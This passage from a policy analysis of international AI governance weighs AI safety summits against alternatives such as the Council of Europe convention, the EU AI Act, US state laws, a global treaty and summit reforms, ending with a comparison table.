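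Some of this is easy to check, such as whether the repository exists. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Mistral had signed, but in June it still had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

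The Paris Call names both the Seoul commitments and the September call as groundwork. This shows that voluntary texts are leading to more voluntary texts, but not that they are leading to law. For now, the September call is another declaration, though with better follow-up than most.

The call's signatories could easily do something binding. Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Canada signed both the call and the Council of Europe's convention. If those four ratified the convention, it would have the five ratifications it needs, three of them from Council members, and would come into force without anyone else's consent. This would do little for frontier safety, given the convention's exemptions, but leaders who want a new international institution could reasonably start with the treaty they have already signed. A bill for mandatory testing in one of the countries without such a law would be a stronger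 sign of commitment.

### Smaller meetings

On the eve of the main New Delhi meetings, the British think tank Chatham House argued in *Do AI summits work?* (2026) that solutions would come from smaller expert or regional gatherings, which could test an idea before larger meetings spread it. Its main complaint about the summits was that they had too many participants and agendas. It also argued that meetings led by scientists can build trust between countries whose governments distrust each other.

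The evidence for small meetings is fairly good when they have a technical task. The network of AI safety institutes has few members and has run joint tests, and treaties negotiated by smaller groups tended to do better in the pooled research. Governments agreed to form the network at the Seoul summit, so small meetings and summits need not compete.

A small meeting can produce a vague text too. On 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers "committed to explore collaboration" in a series of "potential areas", including the testing of advanced models, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The two governments are friendly and had no rival to placate, yet their wording is as loose as Bletchley's. The week before, a Nordic and Baltic forum in Copenhagen agreed 17 recommendations. New Nordics AI's *Pohjoismaiden ja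 Baltian maiden yhteinen tekoälyfoorumi esittelee suosituksia tekoäly-yhteistyön tiivistämiseksi* (2026) highlights five of them, which cover subjects such as health care, energy and education rather than dangerous models.

The number of countries involved therefore explains only part of the weakness of summit texts. Officials also write vaguely when they have not decided what they are willing to do, and negotiating in a smaller group does not change that. It also does not bring in the United States and China, and Chatham House concedes that many governance efforts cannot start without them.

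### A global treaty

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and staff of leading AI companies, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). A month before that deadline, governments were not close to reaching one.

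The most obvious obstacle to a treaty is American opposition. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Even a president who supported a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. China speaks more favorably of global governance but is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization. By July 2026, 29 countries had agreed to establish it, none of them Western, and some of the experts at the Brookings meeting thought it was mostly for show. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips and AI.

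Both countries also fear falling behind, and neither could easily tell whether the other was cheating. A model's weights are hard to find because they can be stored on any suitable computer. The chips used for training are easier to find, because a frontier model needs many thousands of them in large buildings that use a lot of power. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would also have to establish what the chips were used for, which the owner would want to keep secret.

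Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. This would not require any foreign government's consent, but it would require prosecutors and politicians willing to act against companies that their own economies depend on.

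The chance of a strong treaty within the next few years is probably no more than one in ten. A serious accident could raise it quickly, which is a good reason to draft a text in advance but a weaker reason not to hold summits in the meantime.

### A better summit

Since the summits will continue, the easiest alternative is to improve them. In a post for the research organisation GovAI before the 2025 Paris summit, Lucia Velasco argued that the series should concentrate on advanced AI, include companies and civil society, and work closely with the safety institutes. Velasco's *The AI Summit Series* also proposed a framework of multi-year aims and working groups that carry over from one host to the next.

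She and 13 co-authors, including Bengio, have since renewed proposals that Oxford researchers first published in January 2025. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco and colleagues (2026) observe that the series still relies on informal arrangements, a temporary secretariat and agendas set by each host. They propose two tracks of participation, so that wider attendance does not displace sustained work on frontier AI. They also want a lasting secretariat, jointly planned agendas, and technical meetings to complement the summits.

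These changes would make it harder for a host to drop earlier work, as France did with the risk thresholds. A secretariat could at least keep a public list of earlier promises and ask each government what it had done to keep them. It could not force them to answer, but most governments at the nuclear summits reported voluntarily.

The obstacle is the hosts, because a government pays for a summit partly to choose its subject, and a permanent secretariat would limit that choice. Two tracks might also offend countries left out of the frontier group, as the guest list did at the nuclear summits. Still, a host could try most of these changes without a treaty or unanimous consent, so they are far more likely to happen than anything that depends on the Senate.

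Switzerland's aims for the Geneva summit are loose enough to allow all of these reforms, but they require none. The June 2027 date is convenient because the UN's second Dialogue meets in New York a month earlier, and Britain wants to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency that year. The Swiss hosts could review the promises made in New Delhi and ask each government to bring a pledge with a deadline. One obvious pledge would be to ratify the Council of Europe's convention. Switzerland itself may not be ready to ratify it, because its government planned only to have draft legislation by the end of 2026.

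### Do summits crowd out stronger action?

If summits displaced better policies, we would expect to find officials moved off other work, laws stalled because of a summit, or ministers citing a declaration as a reason not to legislate.

There is little evidence on whether summits take staff away from other work. Velasco points out that senior people cannot attend every AI event. The G7, the UN and China all held major meetings on AI within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, which supports her point. But with so many meetings, cancelling one annual summit would free only a small part of the time that officials spend on them. Neither Spielkamp nor Velasco identifies a team that left a law unfinished to prepare a summit. Staffing records from the ministries involved would settle the question, but governments rarely publish them.

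Britain is the best place to look for a law delayed by a summit, because the department that organised the Bletchley summit would also have to prepare the promised bill on powerful AI models. British press reports in early 2025 attributed the bill's delay to ministers' wish to stay close to the Trump administration, a reason that would have applied without any summit.

On 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, the European Commission adopted a work programme that dropped its proposed directive on AI liability because, it said, governments were unlikely to agree on it. Leaders in Paris talked a good deal about lighter regulation that week, so the summit and the decision may have reflected the same mood, but the timing does not show that the summit caused the decision.

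Governments have used voluntary texts as an excuse to avoid binding rules at least twice. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department about mandatory rules in 2024, the department pointed to the Seoul agreements. In November 2023, weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the AI Act's binding duties for the most general models with codes of conduct, which they said could follow G7 principles. The Act kept its binding duties. Although the three governments did not invoke the Bletchley declaration, the episode shows how a summit declaration could do harm.

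The Paris Call has raised the same worry. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he does not object to its contents but that it will not work without regulators to follow it up. He adds that Canada's prime minister does not seem to like regulators. If so, the reluctance to regulate came before the declaration, which is at most a convenient cover for it.

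Governments did, however, take stronger action during the period of the summits. The EU reached agreement on the AI Act five weeks after Bletchley, the Council of Europe adopted its convention the week before Seoul, and California and New York passed their laws in the year of the Paris summit. Stronger action might have gone further without the summits, but there are few known cases of a government using a voluntary text to avoid binding rules, and in the clearest one the binding rules prevailed.

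### The alternatives compared

| Alternative | Who is covered | What is binding | Time taken | Delivered by late 2026 | Effect of the summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 20 countries and the EU have signed | All of it, once in force | Two years to write, over two more waiting | One ratification | Almost none |
| EU AI Act | Any developer offering a model in the EU | Duties on testing and reporting, with fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover | Over five years to full powers | Powers over general-purpose models since August | Helped a little, by spreading safety frameworks |
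| US state laws | Large frontier developers | Following a published framework and reporting incidents | One to two years | California's law in force; New York's starts in January 2027 | Helped a little, in the same way |
| UN Dialogue and panel | All 193 members | Nothing | Under two years from promise to first session | One meeting and a preliminary report | Helped a little, through the scientific report |
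| US–China dialogue | The two leading AI powers | Nothing | Two months so far | A planned channel and an unwritten understanding on military AI | No clear effect |
| September call and Paris Call | About 20 countries; then six governments and ten companies | Nothing | Weeks | Follow-up meetings and plans for a shared repository | Seoul served as groundwork |
| Smaller meetings | A few governments or experts | Usually nothing | Weeks or months | Joint tests and recommendations | Helped, since the institutes' network began at Seoul |
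| Global treaty | Everyone who joins; weak without the US and China | All of it, if agreed | Probably many years | Nothing | No clear effect |
| A better summit | Whoever the host invites | Nothing | Possible by June 2027 | Proposals only | Depends on the next hosts |
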